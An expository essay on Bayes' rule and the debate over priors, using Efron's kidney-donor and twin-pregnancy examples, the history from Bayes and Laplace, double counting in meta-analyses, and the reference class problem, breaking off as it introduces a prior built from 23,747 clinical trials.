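# Bayes' rule, indirect evidence and the objections to subjective priors

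## Direct and indirect evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities when new information arrives. It combines the probabilities someone gives to the possible answers before seeing an observation (the prior distribution) with the observation itself to produce revised probabilities (the posterior distribution). Thomas Bayes, an English nonconformist minister, worked it out before his death in 1761, and his friend Richard Price had it published in 1763. Hardly any statistician disputes the formula, but statisticians have long disagreed about what prior a scientist may use when nobody has relevant past cases to count, and whether anyone else should then believe the result.

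The dispute over priors matters because a prior brings the experience of other people and other cases into the analysis. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Bradley Efron (2010) calls evidence direct when each piece of data bears directly on the question being asked. In a clinical trial of a new drug, for example, each patient's outcome is direct evidence about that drug. He uses "indirect evidence" for useful information that has no obvious direct application to the question, such as the results of earlier trials on closely related drugs. Similarly, a baseball player's own hits are direct evidence of how well he bats, while other players' hits are indirect evidence.

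Whether evidence is direct or indirect depends on the question. In an exercise in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, Efron and Hastie describe a treatment that cured 82% of the 500 patients in a study, and ask whether someone thinking of taking it should believe the 82%. The study is direct evidence of how the treatment does in patients like those 500, but indirect evidence of how it will do for the person deciding, who was not one of them.

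### A kidney donor aged 55

Non-Bayesian methods also use indirect evidence, as an example from Efron shows. In Brian Myers's kidney laboratory at Stanford, 157 healthy volunteers went through a somewhat arduous series of tests. Each received one overall score, with higher scores being better, and the scores tended to fall with age. The laboratory then had to judge how good the kidneys of a possible donor aged 55 were, but it was not practical to put him through the tests.

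Only one of the 157 volunteers was 55, and that person's score of −0.01 is the only direct evidence for that age. The alternative is to fit a straight line to all the points by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, and read off its height at 55. That gives −1.46, a good deal worse. Efron thinks most statisticians would prefer −1.46.

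Efron and Hastie give the fitted line as score = 2.86 − 0.079 × age, so the fitted score falls by about 0.079 of a point per year. (The slope is rounded, so the formula gives −1.49 at age 55 instead of −1.46.) For a volunteer aged 30, subtracting 25 years' worth of decline, almost 2 points, gives a guess at what that person would score at 55. Adjusting all 157 volunteers' scores to age 55 in this way and averaging them gives exactly the height of the line at 55. The estimate for the donor therefore uses every volunteer's score, adjusted for age, without Bayes' rule or an explicit prior.

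The estimate relied instead on the assumption that kidney function declines in a straight line. Efron and Hastie also fitted a more flexible curve, which follows the points locally. It gives −1.27 at age 50 and −1.91 at 60, compared with −1.07 and −1.86 for the straight line, so the choice hardly matters for this donor. The shapes differ more among younger people, where the curve is flat between 25 and 35 while the line keeps falling. *To Think Like a Statistician* (Efron, 2026) plots a different kidney measure for 159 of Myers's volunteers, and that measure declines faster at older ages. Anyone who uses other cases as evidence has to specify how they relate to the case at hand, with or without a prior.

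Efron describes the donor's estimate as "borrowing strength" from the 156 volunteers who are not 55, a phrase from the American statistician John Tukey. The phrase goes back to Tukey's election-night work for the television network NBC. According to Fienberg (2011), in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, Tukey led a team from 1962 that projected results before most polling places had reported. A few early returns are weak evidence about a whole state, so the team supplemented them with past results, polls, partial county counts and political scientists' judgement about which earlier election the present one most resembled. David Brillinger, a member of the team, recalled that Tukey wanted "improved" estimates and called the problem one of borrowing strength. Tukey never let the team publish its methods, always saying it was "too soon".

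In 1986, David Freedman and William Navidi objected to a proposal by statisticians to correct the United States census for people it had missed, partly because the method borrowed strength, using data from one state to adjust the population of another. Fienberg answers that frequentists now routinely borrow across areas, so the remaining objection is legal. His answer is fair about the mathematics, but whether two states are alike in the way the method needs is a question of fact, and a state that would lose from the adjustment has good reason to contest the claim that they are alike.

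### How far to trust a number

We need to define some terms before we can say that −1.46 is a better answer than −0.01. A *parameter* is an unknown number that describes the world, such as the average score healthy 55-year-olds would get if the laboratory tested all of them. A *probability model* gives the probability of each possible observation for each value the parameter might have. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability p, the model for two independent tosses gives two heads a probability of p², which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.81 when p = 0.9.

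An *estimate* is a guess at the parameter, computed from data, and its *standard error* measures how far such a guess typically strays from the truth. For the average x̄ of n independent observations the usual formula is

standard error = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

The four scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 have an average of 5. Their squared deviations add up to 20, so the standard error of the average is √(20/12), or about 1.3. Calculating it requires no data beyond the four scores. Efron calls it a wonderful fact that the data used to make an estimate can also be used to assess its accuracy.

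The *normal distribution* is the symmetrical bell-shaped curve that many measurements roughly follow. Its centre and its standard deviation, which measures the spread, define the curve. About 95% of cases fall within two standard deviations of the centre. Francis Galton's 1886 data on the heights of 928 adult children have this shape, with most heights near 68 inches and fewer and fewer further away on either side. Estimates often scatter around the truth in the same way, which is why statisticians like to quote an estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

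Efron and Hastie put the standard error of the line at 0.19 at age 50 and 0.26 at age 60, so it is roughly 0.22 at 55. Two standard errors either way give a range from about −1.9 to −1.0 for the *average* 55-year-old. Individuals vary far more, and the published standard errors imply that single volunteers scatter around the line with a standard deviation of a little under 2. The one volunteer aged 55, who scored −0.01, was therefore above the average for that age by an unremarkable amount. The donor could easily be a point or two off the line as well. But a prediction from the line still tends to be closer than one from the single volunteer, because its error comes mainly from the donor's own deviation from the average, without the volunteer's deviation added.

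Other questions call for a yes or no, such as whether a difference between two groups is due to chance. Efron and Hastie compare the activity of one gene, number 136, in 72 patients with two types of leukaemia. It averages 0.752 in the 47 patients with one type and 0.950 in the 25 with the other. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the gene behaves alike in both diseases (the null hypothesis). Here it is 0.0036, or about one chance in 280. People often misread it as the probability that the gene behaves alike in both diseases. Efron and Hastie describe a small p-value as a statement of surprise, but other genes provide indirect evidence that makes the result for gene 136 less surprising. The researchers measured 7,128 genes, and 400 others gave a larger value on the same test.

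The *type I error rate* is how often a method declares an effect when there is none. If researchers announce an effect whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, and they test 100 treatments that do nothing, they will wrongly announce about five effects. Kass (2010), in *Comment*, remarks that such errors have unusually immediate consequences in clinical trials, because the decision that follows affects many patients. In the laboratory science that Kass knows best, a statistical result is one rough step in a longer chain of inference.

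A *confidence interval* gives a range in place of a single guess. Efron (2012), in *A 250-Year Argument*, uses the example of 22 students who each took two tests, in mechanics and in vectors. The correlation between their marks was 0.498, where 1 would mean that one mark predicted the other perfectly and 0 that there was no linear relation. A method developed by Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of frequentist statistics, produces a 90% interval from 0.164 to 0.717. The lower end is the true correlation at which a sample of 22 would show 0.498 or more only 5% of the time, and the upper end is the true correlation at which it would show 0.498 or less only 5% of the time. The interval is surprisingly wide because 22 students provide little evidence about the true correlation. With 88 students, the interval is narrower, from 0.415 to 0.662.

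### What the 90% means

Frequentists and Bayesians give different accounts of that 90%.

To a frequentist, the true correlation is a fixed number that either lies between 0.164 and 0.717 or does not, so a frequentist assigns no probability to its being there. The 90% describes Neyman's method, which will capture the true value nine times in ten over a statistician's career, regardless of what the true values are or what anyone believed beforehand. This makes the method attractive because a sceptic who accepts the probability model can accept the guarantee without agreeing with the statistician about anything else.

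A Bayesian uses probability to express how strongly the available information supports a claim, though Bayesians disagree about whether this is one person's belief or something the evidence determines. A Bayesian can therefore assign probabilities to an unknown correlation, and "there is a 90% probability that it lies in this range" can be taken literally. The statement is about these 22 students and this correlation. To many Bayesians, the frequentist guarantee seems to answer the wrong question, because it averages over hypothetical data sets that nobody collected.

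Fienberg, who argues for Bayesian methods in public life, writes that frequentists examine the probability of the data given a hypothesis, while Bayesians examine the probability of a hypothesis given the data. Most people who consult a statistician probably want the second. Calculating it requires a prior as well as the data and a probability model, and a different prior gives a different answer. According to Efron, Bayesians aim for the best possible performance if their prior is correct, while frequentists hope to do reasonably well whatever the correct prior might be.

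### Why direct evidence prevailed

Fienberg notes that reasoning from a prior was virtually the only approach to statistical inference until well into the twentieth century. Critics had attacked the prior since the mid-nineteenth century, but they had no working alternative until Ronald Fisher, Neyman and Egon Pearson built one in the 1920s. Fisher's main tool was maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, calls it "a theory of direct evidence". It needed no prior, came with its own measure of accuracy, and suited the small experiments and limited computing power of the time. Government statistical offices moved in the same direction. They came to treat random sampling as the basis of inference and disapproved of statistical models of any kind.

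Direct evidence was preferred partly for convenience, but Efron also ties the preference to scientific objectivity, because a result that rests on the cases under study does not depend on who did the analysis. Such objectivity matters most where the parties distrust one another, and drug regulators still insist on it. Efron adds the practical difficulty that well-founded priors are rare in science, since researchers like new questions, on which there is little past experience.

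The preference for direct evidence had drawbacks. Gelman (2010), in *Bayesian Statistics Then and Now*, rejects the idea that sticking to direct evidence is the cautious choice. Estimates from a handful of local observations are noisy and get "jerked around by whatever data happen to come by", whereas an estimate that also draws on a larger body of experience changes only when the new data are strong enough. The donor's estimate of −0.01, for example, uses only direct evidence and is the worse guide. Greenland (2010), in *Comment*, complains that researchers applied tools made for designed experiments to observational data, where they do not fit. From the 1990s, laboratory devices also began to measure thousands of genes at once, so that the data on each gene came with data on thousands of others that might be relevant to it. Efron concludes that nobody can rely entirely on direct evidence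 with such data, but that indirect evidence is nonetheless dangerous to use.

Kass takes indirect evidence to include anything that could in principle help to form a prior, and thinks its logic is less of a problem than the unclear relevance of the related cases. Sometimes the relevance is clear, as when a doctor tells expectant parents what share of twins are identical. That figure is based on a great many births, and the parents accept it. A company's confidence in its own drug is also information of a sort, and Bayes' rule applies the same arithmetic to both. The two priors differ in where they come from and who has reason to accept them.

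## How Bayes' rule combines prior odds with a likelihood ratio

A physicist and her husband learned from a scan that they were expecting twin boys, and she asked Efron how likely the boys were to be identical. Their doctor had told them that one third of twin births are identical and two thirds are fraternal, which means the twins come from separate eggs.

Efron worked in *odds*, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The doctor's figures give prior odds of identical to fraternal of (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. The scan favours identical twins. They are always the same sex, so they are both boys half the time, whereas fraternal twins are both boys only a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1/2)/(1/4), or 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

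posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/2 × 2 = 1.

Odds of r correspond to a probability of r/(1 + r), so odds of 1 correspond to a probability of one half. Efron answered "50/50", and his friend thought he was guessing. He suspects that "three-sevenths to four-sevenths" would have impressed her more. Efron (2013) reports in *Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century* that the twins turned out to be fraternal, but a probability of one half is compatible with either outcome.

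Efron checks the answer with a two-by-two table of probabilities. The same table for 300 typical twin births looks like this:

| | Same sex | Different sexes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fraternal | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The scan puts the couple in the same-sex column, which has equal numbers of identical and fraternal pairs. Half the pairs of each type in that column are boys, so counting only the pairs of boys leaves 50 of each type, and the odds are still even.

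The table also shows why Efron describes the rule as a filter on past experience. The doctor's figure of one third comes from births of every kind, most of which were not pairs of boys. Once the scan has ruled out the mixed pairs, all of which are fraternal, the couple can compare themselves with births like their own. They must still accept that the doctor's figure is accurate and applies to them, which Efron calls a leap of faith, though an easy one here.

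### Why the rule holds

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the share of B cases that are also A cases:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, the same definition gives P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H). Substituting this into the formula for P(H | E) gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

For the twins, P(E) is the overall probability of two boys, which is (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/3. The probability of identical twins given two boys is then (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2, as before.

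The odds form comes from writing the same equation for a rival hypothesis K and dividing one equation by the other. P(E) appears in both and cancels:

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)].

So nobody has to work out how probable the observation was overall. Even a very improbable observation leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally improbable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is also 2 whether the couple describe the scan as "two boys" or "same sex". The probability of two boys is 1/2 if the twins are identical and 1/4 if they are fraternal, and the probability of the same sex is 1 if they are identical and 1/2 if they are fraternal.

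When there are more than two possible answers, the rule says that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

π(θ | x) = c · π(θ) · f_θ(x).

Here θ is the unknown, π(θ) is its prior distribution, and f_θ(x) is the probability of the observation x if θ is the true value. The constant c makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The *likelihood* is f_θ(x) with x fixed at the observed value and θ varying. For example, if a measurement scatters normally around θ and comes out at 5, the likelihood is a bell-shaped curve over the possible values of θ that peaks at 5.

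### Bayes, Price and Laplace

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes asked what can be inferred about the probability of an event from the number of times it has happened and failed to happen. This probability has infinitely many possible values. He imagined throwing a ball onto a level table, where it was equally likely to stop anywhere, and drawing a line through the place where it stopped. He then imagined throwing another ball many times and counting how often it stopped on a given side of the line. The position of the line fixes the probability x that the ball stops on that side. If it stops there p times and fails to q times, the likelihood is proportional to x^p(1 − x)^q. Because the line was equally likely to be anywhere, the posterior is proportional to the same expression.

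In Bayes's example of a ball thrown onto a table, the prior is a physical fact about how the ball is thrown. Bayes then argued that the same flat prior suits any event about which nothing is known beforehand. He may well have been the first person to doubt this use of the prior. According to Price's covering letter, Bayes at first simply assumed it, but came to think that not everyone would find it reasonable, so he kept it out of the mathematics and gave his reasons for it in a separate note.

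Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, credits Price with about half of the published paper, including all the numerical examples. In the simplest example, an event has happened in the only trial so far. The posterior density for x, the event's probability on each trial, is then proportional to x. A quarter of the posterior probability lies below x = 1/2, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the event is more likely than not to happen on any trial. After p successes and no failures, these odds are 2^(p+1) − 1 to 1.

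Price applied this to a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun rise. He did not count the first sunrise, because it only showed the newcomer that the sun could rise. He gave the odds of 3 to 1 after the sun's first return. Stigler notes that it was unusual at the time to allow for a hypothesis suggested by the data.

Price had offprints made under a bolder title, which described the essay as a way to find the "Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, argues from this that Price almost surely, and Bayes quite possibly, wanted to answer the philosopher David Hume. Hume had argued in 1748 that a report of a miracle is more likely to be false than true, because long experience counts against miracles. Price replied in 1767 that even after a million high tides in a row, there is an appreciable chance that the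 tide will some day fail.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published his own version of Bayes' rule in 1774. Kuusela (2012), in *Laplace*, thinks that Bayes's essay was not yet known in France. Laplace at first treated all possible causes of an event as equally probable beforehand, and proved the version with unequal priors only in 1814. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) gives his formula for the probability of another success after n successes in a row, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds on the sun's rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Such a person has prior information that a flat prior leaves out.

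### A prior as extra data

Laplace's fraction is the share of successes after adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, to the real ones. Many other priors also act like extra data, and this is clearest with the normal distribution.

Suppose the prior for an unknown θ is N(m, t²), a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation t. An estimate x then arrives, which scatters normally around θ with standard error s. Multiplying the two bell-shaped curves means adding their exponents, −(θ − m)²/2t² and −(x − θ)²/2s². The sum is again a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another normal distribution, with

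posterior mean = (m/t² + x/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/t² + 1/s²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean m and the estimate x, with weights 1/t² and 1/s². Halving the standard error of an estimate therefore quadruples its weight. Efron writes the same mean as m + B(x − m), where B = t²/(t² + s²). The posterior mean is thus a fraction B of the way from the prior mean to the estimate, or halfway if t and s are equal. This pull of the estimate towards the prior mean is called shrinkage.

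For the kidney donor aged 55, the fitted line gave −1.46, and individuals scattered around it with a standard deviation of roughly 2, so N(−1.46, 2²) is a reasonable prior for his score. Suppose he took a shorter test with a standard error of 1 and scored 0.54, two points above the line. The prior has a weight of 1/4 and the test a weight of 1, so B is 0.8 and the posterior mean is −1.46 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.14. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.89, smaller than the prior's or the test's alone.

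The prior here has a quarter of the weight of one test. More generally, if single observations have variance σ² and the prior has mean m and variance σ²/k, then n observations with average x̄ give a posterior mean of (km + nx̄)/(k + n). Someone with no prior who had already made k observations averaging m would get the same estimate. If the donor took the short test four times and averaged 0.54, the estimate would move to 0.42, and with more tests the prior would hardly matter.

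A confident prior has the opposite effect. If a doctor insisted on a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for the donor, the prior would weigh as much as 100 short tests, and a critic could fairly ask what evidence justified that weight. Another drawback is that the posterior variance does not depend on the test result, x. A result that contradicts the prior leaves the posterior as narrow as one that agrees with it, although most people would take the contradiction as a sign that something was wrong with the prior or the test.

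### Updating in sequence

The posterior odds after one observation can serve as the prior odds for the next. In an example from Laplace, an urn contains two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Either both balls are white or there is one of each colour, and Laplace treats these as equally probable at the start. A white draw is certain if both balls are white and has a probability of 1/2 if only one is, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Each white draw therefore doubles the odds in favour of two white balls, from 1 to 2 after the first draw and to 4 after the second.

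Treating the two draws as a single observation gives the same result. Two white draws have probability 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if there is one of each colour, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The probability that both balls are white is therefore 4/5, and the probability that a third draw will be white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. If someone had filled the urn by tossing a coin for each ball, one of each colour would have been twice as probable as two whites. The prior odds would have been 1/2 and the final odds 2.

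Efron's example of updating on a larger scale is Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight, which combined earlier polls with new ones every day during the 2012 US presidential campaign. It correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states.

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way requires the observations to be independent *once the hypothesis is fixed*. Laplace's draws meet this condition, because someone who knew what was in the urn would learn nothing about the second draw from the first. For someone who does not know, drawing a white ball first raises the chance that the second is white from 3/4 to 5/6.

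### Errors that a good prior does not prevent

Suppose the expectant couple have a second scan, and it shows two boys again. If the scans are accurate, the second was bound to show two boys whether the twins were identical or fraternal, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay even. Multiplying by 2 again would count the same evidence twice, raising the odds of identical twins to 2 to 1 and the probability to two thirds. After ten scans, the odds would be 512 to 1. The same error occurs when the prior already includes the new evidence. If the doctor had counted only same-sex twins and told the couple that half are identical, applying the scan's factor of 2 to that figure would also give two thirds.

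Double counting is a practical problem in meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. Entering a study twice doubles its weight and makes the pooled result look more precise without adding any information. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, looked at 84 published reports of trials of ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery. Fourteen of the reports repeated data from other reports without a clear cross-reference, and some of these duplicates shared no author with the original. In the original reports on the most duplicated comparison, 6.4 patients had to take the drug for one to be spared vomiting. Adding the duplicates lowered the number to 4.9, which made the drug look 23% more effective than it was.

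Sometimes a meta-analysis counts only part of a study twice. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of antibiotics for ear infections that included a trial with three groups of children: 178 and 189 on long courses, and 197 on a short course. The analysts compared each long course with the short one and entered the results as two studies, of 375 and 386 patients, so they counted the 197 twice. The same people can also appear in studies by different teams. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* (Hussein, Nevill and colleagues, 2022) discusses a review of COVID-19 and ethnicity that found four studies based on the same British database, UK Biobank. When the reviewers removed overlapping studies, the estimated risk of infection for Asian people relative to white people fell from 1.63 to 1.50, and its interval widened. Anyone who takes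 a prior from one review and updates it with another should first check how many studies the two have in common.

Related observations cause a milder form of the same problem. Senn criticizes a Bayesian analysis of whether trihalomethanes, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in water, reduce birth weight. It combined studies of people with studies of rats, and treated each rat pup as an independent observation, although pups from one litter share a mother. If the weights of littermates have a correlation of 0.5, ten pups from one litter provide about as much information as two unrelated pups. Counting them as ten gives the animal studies far too much weight.

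The likelihood also depends on how the observation came to be reported. Suppose the couple hear only that "one of the twins is a boy". If the technician picked one baby at random and reported its sex, the chance of hearing this is 1/2 for both kinds of twins, and the probability of identical twins stays at one third. If the technician was asked whether there was at least one boy, the chance of a yes is 1/2 for identical twins and 3/4 for fraternal ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2/3, and the probability of identical twins drops to one quarter.

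Laplace similarly argued that because witnesses may deceive or be mistaken, more extraordinary events need stronger proof. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black, and a witness misreports the colour once in a thousand draws. If the witness reports a white ball, the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 are multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.001, or 999, so the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the ball was black. Someone who treated the report as the draw itself would be certain that the ball was white.

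Whether a scientific result is published, and how often, can depend on what the result is. The ondansetron trials that were published more than once reported much larger benefits than the others, with one patient spared vomiting for every 3.9 treated, compared with one for every 9.5 in the other trials. A reader who updated on every report would have counted the more favourable results more than once.

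Some features of how data were collected, however, do not affect the likelihood ratio. Efron imagines a team that tests its data repeatedly during a seven-year drug trial and stops the first time the p-value reaches 0.05. This might raise the type I error rate from 5% to, say, 15%, and a frequentist regulator would reject the result. In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior depends only on the final data. The decision to stop depended on results that the team reported in full. Given those results, stopping was equally probable under either hypothesis, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Efron calls this convenient but potentially dangerous, especially when the prior has no firm basis in past experience.

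No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Efron imagines a doctor whose estimate came from only three pairs of twins. If all three had been fraternal, simple counting would have given identical twins a probability of zero, and not even a DNA test could have changed it. Laplace's formula, which adds one success and one failure to the counts, would have given one fifth. The couple's actual doctor did not need this correction, because the figure of one third was based on perhaps millions of births.

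## Priors counted from a large reference population

The doctor's figure of one third is persuasive because anyone can check it. Efron later asked a colleague in epidemiology, who confirmed it. The figure does not depend on the doctor's feelings about this pregnancy, so a different doctor with the same statistics would have given the same answer.

The figure is partly an estimate, because birth registers record the sex of twins but usually not whether they came from one egg. Statisticians generally estimate the number of fraternal pairs with a rule the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg proposed in 1901. Half of fraternal pairs are a boy and a girl, so doubling the number of boy-girl pairs gives the number of fraternal pairs, and the rest are identical. Anyone can repeat this calculation or dispute its assumption that the sexes of fraternal twins are independent.

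### A doctor who has seen three sets of twins

In a variant of the story, Efron supposes that the doctor has no such statistics and has seen only three sets of twins, two of them fraternal. The proportion p of twins who are identical is then uncertain, and Efron describes it with a *beta distribution*. A beta(a, b) distribution spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1 in proportion to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Someone who starts with a flat distribution, which is beta(1, 1), and then sees one identical and two fraternal pairs ends up with beta(2, 3), which has a mean of 2/5.

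To find the probability that the couple's boys are identical, let E[p] be the mean of p. Before the scan, the probability of identical twins who are both boys is E[p] × 1/2, and the probability of fraternal twins who are both boys is (1 − E[p]) × 1/4. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives

P(identical | two boys) = (E[p]/2) / (E[p]/2 + (1 − E[p])/4) = 2E[p] / (1 + E[p]).

With E[p] = 2/5 the answer is (4/5)/(7/5), or 4/7. With E[p] = 1/3 it is 1/2, as before.

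The scan is also evidence about p. The probability of two boys is (1 + p)/4, which is higher when identical twins are more common, so the scan makes the higher values of p a little more credible. Averaging 2p/(1 + p) over the beta(2, 3) distribution without accounting for this gives about 0.54 instead of 0.57. Weighting each value by (1 + p)/4 before averaging gives the correct answer of 4/7.

Only the mean of the distribution, then, affects the probability for a single pregnancy. A doctor who had never seen twins and guessed one third would give the couple the same 50% as a doctor who had looked up three million births.

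### What the count adds

The guess changes much more than the count when new evidence arrives. Suppose the guess is a beta(1, 2) distribution and the count is a beta(1,000,000, 2,000,000) distribution, so both have a mean of 1/3. Both doctors then hear about ten more twin births at a nearby clinic, eight of them identical. The mean of the guess rises to 9/13, while the mean of the count stays almost exactly 1/3.

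The two doctors also disagree about pairs of couples. If two couples are each expecting twin boys, the probability that both pairs are identical is 4E[p²]/E[(1 + p)²], which depends on the spread of p as well as its mean. Under the guessed prior, identical twins in one family are evidence that p is high, which makes the other pair more likely to be identical too.

| Source of the one third | One couple | One couple, after the ten births | Two couples, both pairs identical |
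|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, beta(1, 2) | 50% | 82% | 36% |
| Count of three million births | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He compared an urn known to hold black and white balls in equal numbers with an urn in which the proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but Keynes thought the argument for one half has more *weight* in the first. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in his account it always adds weight. He was unsure how much the weight of an argument should matter in practice. The twins example supports his doubt, because weight doesn't help a couple who have to decide today, although it matters to someone deciding whether to look for more evidence first.

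The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a way to measure something similar in *Causal Necessity* (1980). He called a probability *resilient* if it stays nearly the same when further facts from a stated list are taken as given. The philosopher James Joyce connected the two ideas in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). He argued that the weight of someone's evidence typically shows in how stable their probabilities are as new data come in, and need not show in the probabilities themselves. In the table, the guess moves by 32 percentage points and the count barely moves.

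A count also lets other people see how much weight the prior deserves, which a proportion alone does not. Amrhein, Roth and Korner-Nievergelt (2015) had no such count when they reworked Efron's example in *Identical twins and Bayes' theorem in the 21st century*. They treated the couple's boys, who turned out to be fraternal, as a sample of one, and asked what share of all pairs of twin boys are identical. A flat prior gave a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.84. For a prior based on the doctor's information, they chose beta(10,000, 10,000), which gave an interval of 0.49 to 0.51. They admitted that the 10,000 was arbitrary, because nobody had told them how certain the doctor's information was. The number of births behind the one-third figure would have given them a basis for choosing it.

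The resilience of a probability depends on which further facts are considered. Because the prior of one third comes from three million births, ten more births of the same kind would barely change it. A doctor who knew the count and then heard that eight out of ten pairs were identical would have good reason to suspect that the clinic was unusual. But the large count does not keep the prior from changing when the doctor learns something about the couple, for instance that they live in Nigeria or conceived with medical help.

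### Which births to count

Andrew Gelman reviewed the article by Amrhein and colleagues and rejected both their analysis and Efron's. He pointed to an exercise in his textbook, *Bayesian Data Analysis*, which asks for the probability that Elvis Presley, whose twin brother died at birth, was an identical twin. The exercise gives rates of about one birth in 300 for identical twins and one in 125 for fraternal twins, so the prior odds that a twin is identical are 5/12. Knowing that the twin was a brother doubles the odds to 5/6, which gives a probability of 5/11, or about 45%. The calculation is the same as for the physicist's twins, and the answer differs from 50% only because 5/17 of twins, or 29%, are identical under Gelman's figures, instead of a third.

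Both figures are correct, because the proportion of twins who are identical varies from one population to another. Identical twins occur at much the same rate everywhere, in roughly 4 of every 1,000 deliveries, but the rate of fraternal twins varies. Michael Bulmer's *The Biology of Twinning in Man* (1970) put the fraternal rate at between 2 and 3 per 1,000 in Japan and at about 40 among the Yoruba of western Nigeria. On those figures, if a scan showed two boys, the probability that they were identical would have been about three quarters for a Japanese couple and about one in six for a Yoruba couple.

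The fraternal rate also changes over time. Christiaan Monden, Gilles Pison and Jeroen Smits estimated in *Twin Peaks* (2021) that the world had 9.1 twin deliveries per 1,000 in the early 1980s and 12.0 in the early 2010s. With 4 identical pairs per 1,000 deliveries, the later figure gives exactly the doctor's one third. But in the United States, official statistics show that one baby in 53 was a twin in 1980 and one in 30 in 2009. The rate rose largely because mothers were older and more of them had fertility treatment. If the identical rate held steady at 4 per 1,000, the share of American twins who were identical fell from about 42% to 24%. For a couple expecting two boys, the probability that the twins were identical fell from 59% to 38%.

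Fertility treatment can greatly change the probability that twins are identical. If a clinic transferred a single embryo, twins are almost certainly identical, because the embryo split. The rare exceptions are couples who also conceived naturally in the same month. If the clinic transferred two embryos and both implanted, the twins are fraternal unless one embryo was lost and the other split. A prior based on all twin births would be wrong for both couples, even if it included millions of births.

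Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, which the English logician John Venn raised in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any person or event has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of the outcome differs between them. In a later edition, Venn discussed the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. The survival rate for Englishmen aged fifty differs from the rate for consumptives.

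Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify what counts as reliable. If a third of twins in some class are identical, the standard error of the observed share is about 27 percentage points with 3 births, 5 points with 100 and 0.05 points with a million. Each extra condition (the mother's country, her age, her treatment) removes an irrelevant group from the count, but the observed share becomes noisier because fewer births remain. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when there are good figures for Nigerian mothers and for mothers over forty, but none for Nigerian mothers over forty. Someone then has to assume how the effects of country and age combine.

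Alan Hájek, an Australian philosopher, argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nearly every account of probability faces a version of the reference class problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is then no single probability that the boys are identical, but there is one given that they are American twins born in 2009, and another given that one embryo was transferred. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one but, as Hájek acknowledges, it does not settle which of them someone should act on.

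For twins, the difficulty is usually manageable because people know what affects the fraternal rate and can count births accordingly. It is harder to manage in medicine because the next treatment to be tried is, by definition, new.

### More than twenty thousand clinical trials

A doctor reading about a trial of a new drug has no earlier results for that drug. But tens of thousands of other treatments have been tested in randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has gathered many of these trials' results in one database. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) extracted the main result from each of 23,747 of these trials and used the results as a prior for any new trial.

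The obvious obstacle is that the trials measure different things, such as deaths, blood pressure or pain scores. To put them on one scale, they divided each estimated effect b by its standard error s. The result is the trial's *z-value*, and a trial counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if its z-value is beyond 1.96 in either direction. Dividing the unknown true effect β by the same standard error gives the *signal-to-noise ratio*. Because an estimate scatters normally around the true effect with standard error s,

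z = signal-to-noise ratio + random noise with standard deviation 1.

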